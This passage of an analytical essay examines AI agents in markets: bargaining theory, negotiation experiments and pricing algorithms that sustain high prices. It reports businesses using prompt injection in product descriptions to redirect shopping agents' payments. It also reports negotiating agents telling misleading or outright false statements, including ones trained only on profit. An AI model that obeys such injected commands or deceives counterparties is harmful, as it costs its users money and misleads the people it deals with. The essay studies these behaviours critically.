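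Buyers' agents could gain power over prices by waiting, switching or pooling their orders. A person looking for a holiday rental gets tired of negotiating, but as Shahidi and colleagues point out, an agent uses only computing power. It could start bargaining over a summer rental 18 months ahead and keep many negotiations going at once. It could also move its principal off an unsuitable phone contract that a busy person would have left alone. Pooling may be the most powerful method. Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, notes that agents combine buyers' bargaining power by bringing together purchasing decisions that people used to make separately.

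Suppose buyers in the two-seller market pooled their orders and refused to pay more than $12 a unit. If the sellers believed the offer was final, they would accept it, since they would still earn $2 a unit. Buyers would take 88 units instead of 60, and the total gain would be only $2 below its maximum.

But Heath warns that a consumer co-operative that holds out for lower prices sends suppliers a false signal that there is too much of the good. He is right about markets where sellers have no power over prices. If hundreds of small dairy farms already sell milk at cost and the pooled buyers demand a discount, some farms will close even though people valued their milk at more than it cost to produce. In the two-seller market, though, the price signal was already false, and pooling corrects most of the error. So whether a buyers' agent should join a pool depends partly on how much power the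 sellers have over prices.

### An agentic buyer against colluding sellers

*AI and Competition in Agentic Markets* (Calzolari, 2026) tested countervailing power in a simulation where two sellers faced a single buyer over repeated rounds. All three were Q-learning algorithms, which try out actions and keep a running score of how well each one works. The sellers set prices and could remember the previous round, and earlier work had shown that pricing algorithms of this kind learn to keep prices high.

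The buyer's purchases from seller i followed the formula

qᵢ = A − B pᵢ + C pⱼ

where pᵢ is that seller's price and pⱼ is the other seller's. A sets the overall level of demand. B is how much the buyer cuts its purchases from a seller when that seller raises its price, and C is how much it adds when the other seller raises its price. An ordinary buyer would use the values of A, B and C that match its real preferences. The agentic buyer could choose other values from a fixed list, but this was not free, because it then had to buy the amounts that the formula gave.

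The buyer learned to overstate A and B, so it seemed keener to buy and more sensitive to price than it was. It gave the cheaper seller a disproportionate share of its orders. For example, if a $1 price cut would normally bring a seller 5 extra orders, the buyer might make it bring 10. This gave each seller a stronger incentive to undercut the other. The sellers kept coordinating, but they had to set a lower price to keep undercutting from becoming too attractive.

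Prices fell, the buyer bought more, and total welfare rose by 10.8%, reducing the shortfall from full efficiency from 18.76% to 9.99%. The buyer kept most of the gain, but the sellers' profits did not fall, because they sold more units. In this case, an agent loyal to its principal would have acted the same way as one concerned for everyone else.

The result depends on some generous assumptions. The market had only one buyer, so that buyer resembles a large purchasing pool or a firm with two suppliers. One shopper's agent among millions would have no such influence. Calzolari also assumed that the agent knew its principal's preferences perfectly.

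His other results show that agents on the buyers' side can raise prices. In simulations with recommendation systems, which help each buyer find suitable products, sellers raised prices by 7–15%. The systems increased what buyers were willing to pay and made their demand more alike, so sellers lost fewer customers when they charged more. The price rises outweighed the benefits to buyers of better matches and less searching. Even so, each buyer was better off using the system, whatever the others did.

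Sellers and platforms can also fight back. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how a platform controls the rankings and badges that a shopping agent sees, while sellers control the product descriptions and reference prices, and how either can exploit the agent's biases. A platform might also shut out agents that its customers bring. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser that shops for its users, and a federal judge blocked the browser from the store. In August 2026 an appeals court threw out that order, reasoning that the user, not the agent, accesses Amazon's computers. The case continues, and its outcome will affect how easily buyers' agents can switch between stores.

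### Why restraint may need common rules

A developer that accepts that its agent should show some restraint may lose users to competitors that don't. Endörfer and Larue quote Heath's admission that a firm that began to respect his rules on its own would be "quickly eliminated from the marketplace".

Suppose an item is worth $100 to the buyer and $60 to the seller, so a sale creates a gain of $40. Two soft agents split the gain evenly. A tough agent facing a soft one gets $30. Two tough agents also split it evenly when they reach a deal, but 40% of their negotiations fail. The table gives the principal's average gain.

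| Principal's agent | Other side is soft | Other side is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | $20 | $10 |
| Tough | $30 | $12 |

A user does better with a tough agent whatever kind of agent the other side has, so developers have a strong reason to supply one. But when both sides have tough agents, each principal gets $12 instead of $20. Stocker and Lehr foresee such an arms race between bargaining bots, in which each side wastes money on improving its position and people who can afford more computing power have an advantage.

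Heath distinguishes healthy from unhealthy competition, and competition between agent developers can be either. If developers compete to build agents that find cheaper suppliers, buyers gain and inefficient suppliers lose business to better ones. Competing to build more stubborn agents mainly moves money between users and causes more deals to fail. A marketplace could discourage stubbornness with rules such as having each side submit one sealed offer and splitting the difference if the offers overlap. Agents could still make tactical offers, but the rule would apply to all of them, so no developer would lose customers by following it.

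It matters who makes the common rule. If the developers of shopping agents agreed among themselves to stop asking for discounts, they would be raising prices for their own users, even if they called it restraint.

The pressure on a restrained developer may also be weaker than Heath suggests. In a market with 1,000 sellers, the price taker in the earlier example gave up only $4. Users may not notice when their agent wins less money for them, since participants in Project Deal rated both models' deals as almost equally fair. That could change if testers publish scores for how much money each agent wins, and Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for information about agents' performance.

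Heath thinks that a rival's misconduct can excuse a firm's bad behavior but never justify it. The excuse is reasonable for a developer that would lose its users if it alone behaved well. It is much less convincing from a developer that lobbies against a rule that would also bind all its competitors.

### One model on both sides

An estate agent's bargaining style affects her clients and the people they deal with. An AI model may act for millions of principals, and a change in its training can change how it bargains for all of them on the same day. Each principal may be too small to move a price, but the developer's choice of how to train the model can move many prices. A developer with a large share of the market therefore can't defend that choice by saying each principal is a price taker.

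The same model will often act for both the buyer and the seller. Human agents generally need the informed consent of both sides to do this. An AI developer could protect secrets such as the seller's lowest acceptable price by running a separate copy of the model for each side and keeping their information apart. But every extra dollar the model wins for one user would still come from another. Tougher bargaining in these trades therefore gains the users nothing as a group, and they lose whenever a deal fails. So even a developer that cares only about its users has a reason to prefer honest agents that settle quickly.

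That argument works best when people switch sides, as Anthropic's employees could when they traded their belongings. Someone who loses a little as a buyer this week may gain it back as a seller next week. But most tenants never become landlords, so a bargaining style that slightly favours landlords would cost the same people money year after year, even if it created no waste.

The developer or platform may also take a share. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, describe research on 258 British Uber drivers. Uber's system sets both what the passenger pays and what the driver earns. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, its share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%, while drivers' real hourly earnings fell. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. Passengers saw only what they paid and drivers saw only what they earned,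 so neither could tell how much Uber was keeping.

The same article cites the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who observed that people put up with market outcomes partly because nobody in particular sets the price. A tenant whose rent goes up because more people have moved to the city has no one to complain to. If one company's model negotiates for most of the city's landlords and tenants, the tenant can reasonably ask that company why its agents settled on that rent.

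## What happens in thin markets and when one side knows more?

When a landlord and a tenant negotiate over a particular flat, there is often no market price that either could take as given. The tenant knows the most she would pay, the landlord knows the least he would accept, and each has a reason to keep that figure private. Economists have a simple model of this situation, with one buyer, one seller and one object, which can be used to calculate the losses from honest bargaining and who bears them.

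### One buyer and one seller

Let c be the seller's cost, the lowest price at which he would find selling worthwhile, and let v be what the object is worth to the buyer. Each number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other, and each side knows only its own. If the unit is $100, 0.5 means $50. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simple trading rule. The buyer and seller simultaneously submit sealed offers. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, the object is sold at a price halfway between the two. Otherwise the seller keeps it.

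Suppose both sides are honest, so the buyer bids v and the seller asks c. They trade whenever v is above c, which happens half the time, and v then exceeds c by 1/3 on average. The total gain therefore averages 1/6, or 0.167, and each side gets half of that, 0.083. An honest bidder behaves like a price taker here because it ignores how its own bid affects the price.

Now let the seller stay honest while the buyer bids whatever serves her best. If she raises her bid b slightly, she also wins the object from sellers whose cost is just above b, and each of those trades is worth v − b to her. But she pays half of the increase on every trade she would have made anyway, with sellers whose costs run from 0 to b. The two effects balance when

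v − b = b / 2, which gives b = (2/3)v

A buyer who values the object at $90 therefore bids $60. If v is the buyer's value on a scale from 0 to 1, she trades with probability (2/3)v. The asks below her bid average v/3, so the average price is v/2. On average, she gains v/2 per trade and the seller gains v/6. Averaged over all values of v, and including the cases where no trade occurs, the buyer gains 1/9 (0.111) and the seller gains 1/27 (0.037), for a total of 4/27 (0.148).

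If the seller is strategic too, he asks for more than his cost. His lowest possible ask is then above 0, and the buyer's condition becomes v − b = (b − lowest ask) / 2. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this example, the offers are

bid = (2/3)v + 1/12

ask = (2/3)c + 1/4

A seller with zero cost asks 1/4, and using 1/4 as the lowest ask in the buyer's condition gives this bid. The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, so a buyer who would pay $70 and a seller who would take $50 don't trade. Trade happens with probability 9/32, and when it happens the average gain is 1/2. The expected total gain is therefore 9/64 (0.141), or 0.070 for each side.

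| Conduct | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total gain | Worthwhile trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 100% |
| Seller honest, buyer strategic | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.148 | 67% |
| Both strategic | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 | 56% |

If a strategic seller turns honest and the buyer adapts, the total gain rises by 0.007, but the seller loses 0.033, almost half of what he had, and the buyer gains 0.040. A developer that trains an agent to bid honestly against everyone therefore transfers gains from its users to people whose agents bid strategically, and the users' loss is several times larger than the benefit to the market as a whole. Each side does better when both are honest than when both are strategic, but neither would stay honest out of self-interest, because each can gain by bidding strategically against an honest counterpart. Postlewaite and Roberts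 found that this temptation fades in a large market, but this market has only one buyer and one seller.

### What no bargaining rule can achieve

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no cleverer rule than splitting the difference would fix this. Suppose the range of possible costs overlaps with the range of possible values, so the two sides can't be sure a worthwhile trade exists. If both act in their own interest, no bargaining procedure can complete every worthwhile trade while leaving each side free to stay out and using no outside money.

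The theorem covers more than sealed offers, because a mediator could reproduce any procedure, even weeks of haggling by chat, by asking both sides for their true numbers and then making the moves they would have made. A trader who could gain by lying to this mediator could also have gained by making different moves in the original procedure. So it is enough to study mediators to whom both sides report honestly. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, for every worthwhile trade to happen, the payments needed to make honesty worthwhile exceed the gains from trade. In the example above, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 per negotiation, which equals the total gain from all worthwhile trades. They also showed that, in this example, no voluntary rule beats the 9/64 that strategic traders get by splitting the difference.

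That is still 84% of the maximum. The theorem rules out a perfect market for two traders with private information, but Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best available rule always captures at least half of the possible gains from trade. They also proved that no rule can guarantee more than half in every case.

A marketplace could also impose price taking by posting a price of 0.5 that each side can accept or refuse. Neither side would then have any reason to misstate its cost or value. But they would trade only when the seller's cost was below 0.5 and the buyer's value was above it, which happens a quarter of the time. The total gain would average 0.125, which is less than strategic haggling achieves in a market this thin.

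The theorem assumes that traders pursue their own gain, so it does not apply to two agents built to bid honestly. A marketplace might admit only agents whose honesty it had checked, which it could hardly do with people. But principals could still deceive their own agents. A buyer who values the object at $90 could tell her honest agent that it is worth $60 to her, and the agent would unknowingly pass on the false figure.

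### Differences in skill

Both traders in the model are equally good at bargaining. Project Deal tested what happens when traders differ in skill, using goods that people owned. Before the market opened, Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Every agent started with $100. In the version whose trades Anthropic honoured, agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listings, worth just over $4,000 in total. Two of the four versions used only Opus, the stronger model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku, the weaker one.

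The comparison covers 161 items that sold in at least two versions. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Together, these estimates imply that an Opus seller dealing with a Haiku buyer would get about $5 more than a Haiku seller dealing with an Opus buyer, a gap of more than 40% of the median price. One lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $35 when Haiku was. Opus opened at $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku opened at $40 and let a buyer talk the price down.

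Participants with Haiku mostly didn't notice, as their fairness ratings suggested. Anthropic asked people to rank the four bundles of purchases and sales their agents had produced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance. People may have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars, so this doesn't prove that they couldn't detect a larger loss. But it suggests that customers won't reliably discipline a bad agent by leaving it.

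Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay less. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but they had also set much higher asking prices in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

Opus users also completed about two more deals each, so the stronger model did more than shift money between traders. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) found something similar in a much larger experiment of 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who privately knew how strong demand was negotiated with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible gain, before subtracting any cost of delay. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one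 side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

How the gain was divided depended less on general capability. When two models from the same company negotiated, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The best Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the other companies' best models. In Project Deal, both models came from Anthropic, so its result may be a poor guide to which of two rival companies' agents would get the better deal. A firm that wants to protect itself would have to test an agent in the role it will play and against the opponents it will face.

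Instructions mattered a great deal in Liang and Xu's experiment, though they were of a different sort from those in Project Deal. Each agent's prompt included a number for how patient it was, which the other side could see. These numbers accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design could explain in how the agents split the gains. A principal who is in a hurry can therefore create the stubborn agent of bargaining theory just by putting a more patient number in its prompt.

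In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five 2025 models to see what skilled bargaining consists of. The agents had secret limits, and in about a third of the cases no worthwhile trade existed. The most successful model opened far above its cost, then conceded in measured steps. It won the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. As a buyer, a model that conceded quickly got the smallest share and, surprisingly, closed the fewest deals.

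In the earlier example of an arms race between agents, tough bargaining was wasteful because two tough agents often failed to agree. The agent that did best here was demanding at the start but flexible later, and it missed little of the available gain. A rule against stubbornness could therefore allow high opening prices, but it would have to deal with agents that refuse to lower them.

### What happens when agents know more

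Evidence suggests that making both sides reveal their limits may not fix any problems that secrecy causes. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models in three kinds of market and told the agents to maximise their own gains. One market was a thin auction in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single sealed offer. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next pair, and stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the ask.

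Most worthwhile trades went through when agents knew only the ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost, but agents achieved much less of the possible gain when they knew everyone's exact values and costs. With Claude Opus 5.5 in every role, the share achieved fell from 94.6% to 64.1%. For Grok 4.7, it fell from 97.4% to 62.1%.

With full information, the agents could see how much a trade was worth, and they asked for a larger share of it. Suppose a buyer and a seller both know that any price between $30 and $80 would suit them. If the buyer bids $35 and the seller asks $75, they miss a trade worth $50. Sealed offers made this worse because nobody could correct an offer that asked for too much.

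In markets where the agents could talk and make counteroffers, the effect of full information varied by model. With full information, two agents swapping goods achieved 90.8% of the possible gain if they ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, down from 97.7%, and 85.6% if they ran on Claude Sonnet 5, up from 72.1%. Several models used exact information to make what Erdogan and colleagues call extractive counteroffers, which increase the proposer's gain but shrink the total. A marketplace that forced agents to publish their principals' limits could therefore end up with fewer trades, and it would expose people to agents that were good at using that information.

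### Shopping agents that do not shop around

A shopper's agent can usually choose among many sellers, which should protect its principal from hard bargaining and high prices if the agent compares them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to test whether agents do this. Each customer's agent looked for a business that could supply, say, a particular Mexican dish and outdoor seating. It searched a directory, messaged the businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one. An order missing even one required item or amenity was worth nothing to the customer. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

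Some models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool returned the three best matches. Customers did worse when agents used an ordinary search tool, and worse still when it returned more options. Going from three search results to a hundred reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a handful of businesses, however many they could see.

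Agents also strongly favored the first offer to arrive. Depending on the model and the kind of business, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first typically gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

The businesses in the simulation couldn't respond to this habit, but real ones would. Suppose one restaurant offers a price of $14, the agent accepts, and another restaurant offers $10 a minute later. The second restaurant gains nothing from being cheaper, so both have a reason to invest in speed and little reason to cut prices. In Albrecht's example, a seller who asked a cent too much for the same good lost every customer because buyers looked at both prices. An agent that accepts the first tolerable price gives market power to sellers who would otherwise have none, even though it might seem like an ideal price taker.

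Bansal and colleagues also let businesses try to manipulate the agents through their descriptions. Some restaurants claimed fake awards or invented customer reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at nearby competitors. The crudest approach was prompt injection, in which a business hides a command to the agent in its text, such as an order to choose its restaurant whatever the alternatives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although strong prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, prompt injection often redirected all payments to the manipulator. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones did better, so current models may well resist these tricks. There is less reason to think that current models have lost the preference for the first offer, because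 the models that resisted manipulation had it too.

A seller can profit from an agent's weaknesses without knowing about them. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulates a platform and six sellers that learn by trial and error, using Q-learning, while a shopping agent with fixed biases chooses among the sellers' products. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on what sellers pay for prominence. It can also award badges and display decoys, which are inferior products that make another one look good. The sellers choose how much to pay and how heavily to optimise their descriptions for the agent.

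The agent scored each product by the formula

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

and was more likely to choose products with higher scores. Being at the top of the list added 1.30 to a product's score. Going from the worst product on offer to the best added only about 0.1 for quality, so the ranking mattered much more than the products did.

When the platform and the sellers both learned, shoppers' gains fell by 37.1% compared with a market that ranked by quality and had honest descriptions. Gains fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned, but rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned, because the better products earned larger margins and their sellers could spend more on promoting them. Sellers' efforts became harmful once the platform ranked purely by payment, because sellers of poor products could then buy the top spot. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to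 18.6%.

The simulation shows a platform and its sellers each learning to steer a gullible buyer towards worse products. Despite the paper's title, this isn't tacit collusion in the sense of rivals keeping prices high, because a formula fixed every seller's price in advance. Antitrust law mostly deals with agreements between competitors, but here neither side agreed to anything or observed what the other was doing.

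The size of the harm is much less certain than its direction. The shopping agent was a formula, not a language model, and its biases came from published studies of language models and of human choices. Several of the language-model studies predate 2025. The preference for products at the top of the list caused most of the harm, a loss of 29.4% by itself. In one of those studies, Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the page 77% of the time. But Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about equally among three identical businesses, regardless of their position in the list. If good agents can read a short list without favouring the top, much of the predicted loss disappears. In the simulation, when the agent judged products only by quality and price, the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together fell from 19.7 percentage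 points to 0.7.

A developer can therefore protect its users a good deal without making its agent bargain harder. It can have the agent wait for several offers, shuffle them before comparing them and ignore badges it can't verify, none of which harms honest sellers.

### Hard bargaining, silence and lies

An agent can exploit an information gap in several ways, which do different kinds of damage. The buyer who values an object at $90 and bids $60 hides her limit but doesn't lie, because a bid is an offer to pay that amount, and everyone knows that people offer less than their limit. If she writes that $60 is the most she could pay, she is lying. Either way, the seller can refuse, and any deal he accepts still leaves him better off than no deal.

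Hiding a fault in the goods is worse than hiding a price limit, because it produces bad trades as well as preventing some good ones. Suppose a car is worth $3,000 to its owner. It would be worth $5,000 to a buyer if it were sound, but its engine block is cracked, so it is worth only $2,000 to the buyer. If the owner's agent says nothing about the crack and sells the car for $4,000, the owner gains $1,000 and the buyer loses $2,000, so the trade destroys $1,000 of value.

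A false claim about a rival bid falls in between. If an agent invents an offer of $60 for a bike, the buyer may pay $65 instead of $50. The bike is still worth $65 to her, but she paid $15 more because of a lie. Other sellers suffer too, because buyers who learn to distrust such claims will also ignore the true ones.

So there is a good case for letting agents keep their principals' limits secret while requiring them to tell the truth about the goods and about rival offers. The best model in the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues succeeded by opening high, conceding slowly and being willing to wait, and an agent could still do all of this under the rule because none of it requires false statements. Even an agent that discloses its limit can sometimes get a better price. In one run of Project Deal, the agent that bought the folding bike began by advertising that it had up to $100 to spend,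 but paid $65.

Language-model agents don't keep to this line without help. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over groceries such as rice and soap, exchanging messages as well as offers. In some trials only one side knew both sides' price limits. Another language model rated the informed agent's honesty from the transcripts on a scale of 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, 2 means withholding information and 4 means being helpful even against one's own interest. For all five models, the informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. One seller whose limit was $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". The exact figures deserve some caution because a language model did the scoring, but every model's average was well below the score for withholding information.

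The agents earned nothing from their misleading claims. In every model tested, the side that knew both limits got less than half of the gain. When only the seller was informed, buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 70% of it. Game theory predicts that the informed side would get more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think this happened because the uninformed agents opened with extreme offers and the informed ones, who knew how much they could concede, gave way. Having better information is evidently a separate advantage from being able to use it, and in Project Deal only the ability to use it affected how much money each side got.

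Some false statements have no commercial purpose. While arranging a day out with an employee's dog, one agent in Project Deal apologised for a slow reply and blamed it on moving house. Anthropic suspects that the agent was playing the part of a person chatting online. The other side can't easily tell such an invention from a tactical lie, and a rule that forbade only profitable lies wouldn't cover it. Models have also told tactical lies to their suppliers in Vending-Bench, a test in which they run a simulated business.

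Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained agents with profit as the only reward, which gave them no reason to tell the truth. The trained agents got better deals and became less honest. When the buyer and the seller trained together, the result favoured the seller, and their total gain was smaller than the untrained agents had achieved. It isn't clear how much of the trained agents' extra profit came from dishonesty, since misleading claims hadn't helped the untrained ones.

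## How can pricing algorithms raise prices without an agreement?

In the two-seller example, the monopoly price of $55 would not hold if the sellers met only once, because a seller that offered 33.75 units instead of 22.5 would earn about $1,139 rather than $1,012.50. When the same sellers meet every day, a seller thinking of offering more also has to consider how its rival will respond the next day.

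Suppose both follow a rule known as grim trigger. Each offers 22.5 units as long as both have always done so, and after any departure each offers 30 units, the Nash quantity, for good. A seller that departs gains about $126.56 today and loses $112.50 on every later day, because it earns $900 instead of $1,012.50. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next day's profit relative to today's. Its later losses are worth 112.5 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + ...) today, which adds up to 112.5 × δ / (1 − δ), so departing doesn't pay if

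112.5 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 126.56

This holds when δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

Firms easily meet that threshold if they change prices often. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth 99.97 cents today, and even ten sellers sharing this market would need a weight of only about 0.75. But this calculation doesn't explain how sellers that never talk would settle on a price. The same kind of threat can support any price from $40 to $55, so each seller has to guess which price the other has in mind. It also has to guess whether a price cut was an attempt to undercut it or just a clearance sale.

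### Sellers that learn by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether software could solve this problem without instructions to collude. They used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method also used in Calzolari's later simulation of an agentic buyer. Two sellers offered similar products that cost 1 to make. The Nash price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. In each round, each seller chose one of 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price, with only the previous round's prices as input.

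There were 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each algorithm kept a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 scores, one for every price it could charge in every situation. After each round it updated a single score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ, which was 0.95, is again the weight on the next round. The last term makes collusion possible, because a price cut gets a low score if it leads the rival to charge less. At first the algorithms explored by picking prices at random. They did so less and less often, until they always chose the price with the highest score.

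In the main experiment, the profit-gain index averaged 0.85 across 1,000 sessions. It stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 when Calvano and colleagues varied how fast the algorithms learned and how much they explored. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Early laboratory experiments with people almost never found tacit collusion among four or more sellers, though some later ones did.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the algorithms might have failed to learn how to compete. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested cases where collusion made no sense. When they cut the weight on the next round to 0.35, the index dropped to 0.16, not much above the 0.12 that the coarse list of prices could produce alone. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which can't punish rivals, also priced close to the competitive level.

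Calvano and colleagues also forced one seller to cut its price for a single round after learning had finished. In one common case, both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78. Whatever the size of the cut, the other seller responded by lowering its price to about 1.54, and in most cases the price war was over after five to seven rounds. The seller forced to cut lost 3–4% of its long-run profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both sellers lowered their prices further in the next round before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this looks like punishment, because prices that were merely drifting back to a resting point would not be expected to fall further first.

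### Slow learners and identical twins

The algorithms typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. With middling settings the average was 850,000, which would take about eight years at one round every five minutes. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but what the algorithm learns there may not carry over to a new rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms that had never met, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then recovered most of the lost ground in less than a tenth of the original learning time. That would still take tens of thousands of rounds, or a few months at five minutes each. During that time the firms would forgo profits, and the rest of the market would have to stay mostly unchanged.

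Both sellers also ran the same algorithm with the same settings, which may make coordination easier. Calvano and colleagues did not settle whether it does, but they found that differences in cost mattered little. The index was still 0.76 when one seller's cost was half the other's. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) objects that no evidence shows real firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices, and cites work in which enough random exploration eliminated the collusion. This lack of evidence limits what we can infer about today's prices from Q-learning studies. The assumption of identical software is more realistic in industries where competitors buy their pricing tools from the same few vendors.

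### Is it really collusion?

Economists distinguish genuine collusion, which sellers sustain by punishing price cuts, from spurious collusion, in which sellers keep prices high because they haven't discovered that a price cut would raise their profits. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically how spurious collusion can arise among firms that use Q-learning. Once these firms stop experimenting, they can keep charging a high price because they never learned the value of undercutting their rivals.

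Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reran the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and then tested the supposed punishment. They reproduced the price war after a forced price cut, but when they forced a seller to raise its price towards the monopoly level, the rival nearly always responded with a price war too. In 89% of pairs, the sellers' strategies led back to the same prices from all 225 possible starting points, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance.

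They also matched each algorithm with an opponent that played grim trigger and began by cooperating. A seller that understood punishment would have kept its price high, but 77% of the algorithms undercut the opponent within four rounds and set off a permanent price war.

Finally, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable strategy each seller could have used against its actual partner. Like Calvano and colleagues, they found that a single price cut was rarely profitable. But a seller that planned several moves ahead could have earned 17.5% more on average. The gain was 10.4% in five pairs trained by a procedure closer to the original. Calvano and colleagues had reported that sellers lost only about 0.2% by not choosing the best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that figure as the gain from changing one price, whereas their own calculation lets the seller change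 its whole strategy.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) describes a Q-learner that did settle on a clear rule, which was to punish a price cut for exactly one round. So Q-learning can produce genuine collusion, but the price war in the best-known experiment is poor evidence of it.

Buyers pay the same high price either way, but the difference affects how long that price will last. A competitor with better software can profit from spurious collusion, and a new entrant or a retrained algorithm can disrupt it. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched their algorithms with new partners and allowed no further learning, an index of prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13, where 0 is the Nash equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price.

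### Faster repricing

Sellers can also end up with high prices just because one reacts faster than the other. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) analyses markets in which firms update prices at different speeds and use rules that respond to rivals' prices.

Consider two shops with similar products and, to keep the numbers simple, no costs. Each shop sells

84 − 3 × (own price) + 2 × (other shop's price)

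units a week. If they set prices at the same time, each does best by charging $14 plus a third of what the other charges, and both end up at $21. Now suppose one shop changes its price every Sunday, while the other uses software that responds within minutes. If the slow shop raises its price by $3, it can count on the fast shop to follow by $1. It therefore loses fewer customers than it would to a rival whose price stayed put, and it does best to charge $24. The fast shop charges $22.

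| How the fast shop behaves | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets its price at the same time | 21 | 21 | 1,323 | 1,323 |
| Picks its best reply | 24 | 22 | 1,344 | 1,452 |
| Matches the slow shop's price | 42 | 42 | 1,764 | 1,764 |

In the second row, neither shop threatens the other. The fast shop does what is best for itself at each moment, yet both shops earn more than before, at their customers' expense. Brown and MacKay prove that once any firm's pricing rule depends on a rival's price, the ordinary Nash price is no longer an equilibrium.

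The third row shows how much a firm can gain by committing to a rule. If the fast shop instantly matches every price, the slow shop can't win customers from it by cutting its price or lose customers to it by raising its price. So the slow shop charges $42, the monopoly price. The fast shop could then make $2,352 that week by undercutting to $28, so the slow shop can rely on the rule only if the fast shop's owner leaves the software alone. An agent told to "match the market" can therefore create a monopoly price as well as help to maintain one.

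In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) let the fast firm choose a rule that punishes its rival for charging less than a target price. The rule involves a threat, but only one firm has to make it. Prices rise well above the Nash level even if the rival cares only about today's profit, a condition that would rule out ordinary collusion. In some cases buyers are worse off than if the two firms had colluded.

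Sellers can buy this kind of speed. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown note that one vendor charges $249 a month to respond to competitors' price changes within 90 seconds, or $79 a month to respond hourly. Two shops that use the same vendor can therefore differ in speed.

### A learner and a coin flip

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can get close to the monopoly level even when one seller ignores the other's prices and so can't threaten to punish it. Banning pricing rules that punish rivals therefore might not prevent high prices.

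Their result concerns a seller whose algorithm has no regret, meaning that over many rounds it earns almost as much as the best single price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. Such algorithms are a standard tool, and a firm could reasonably see having no regret as a sign that its software works.

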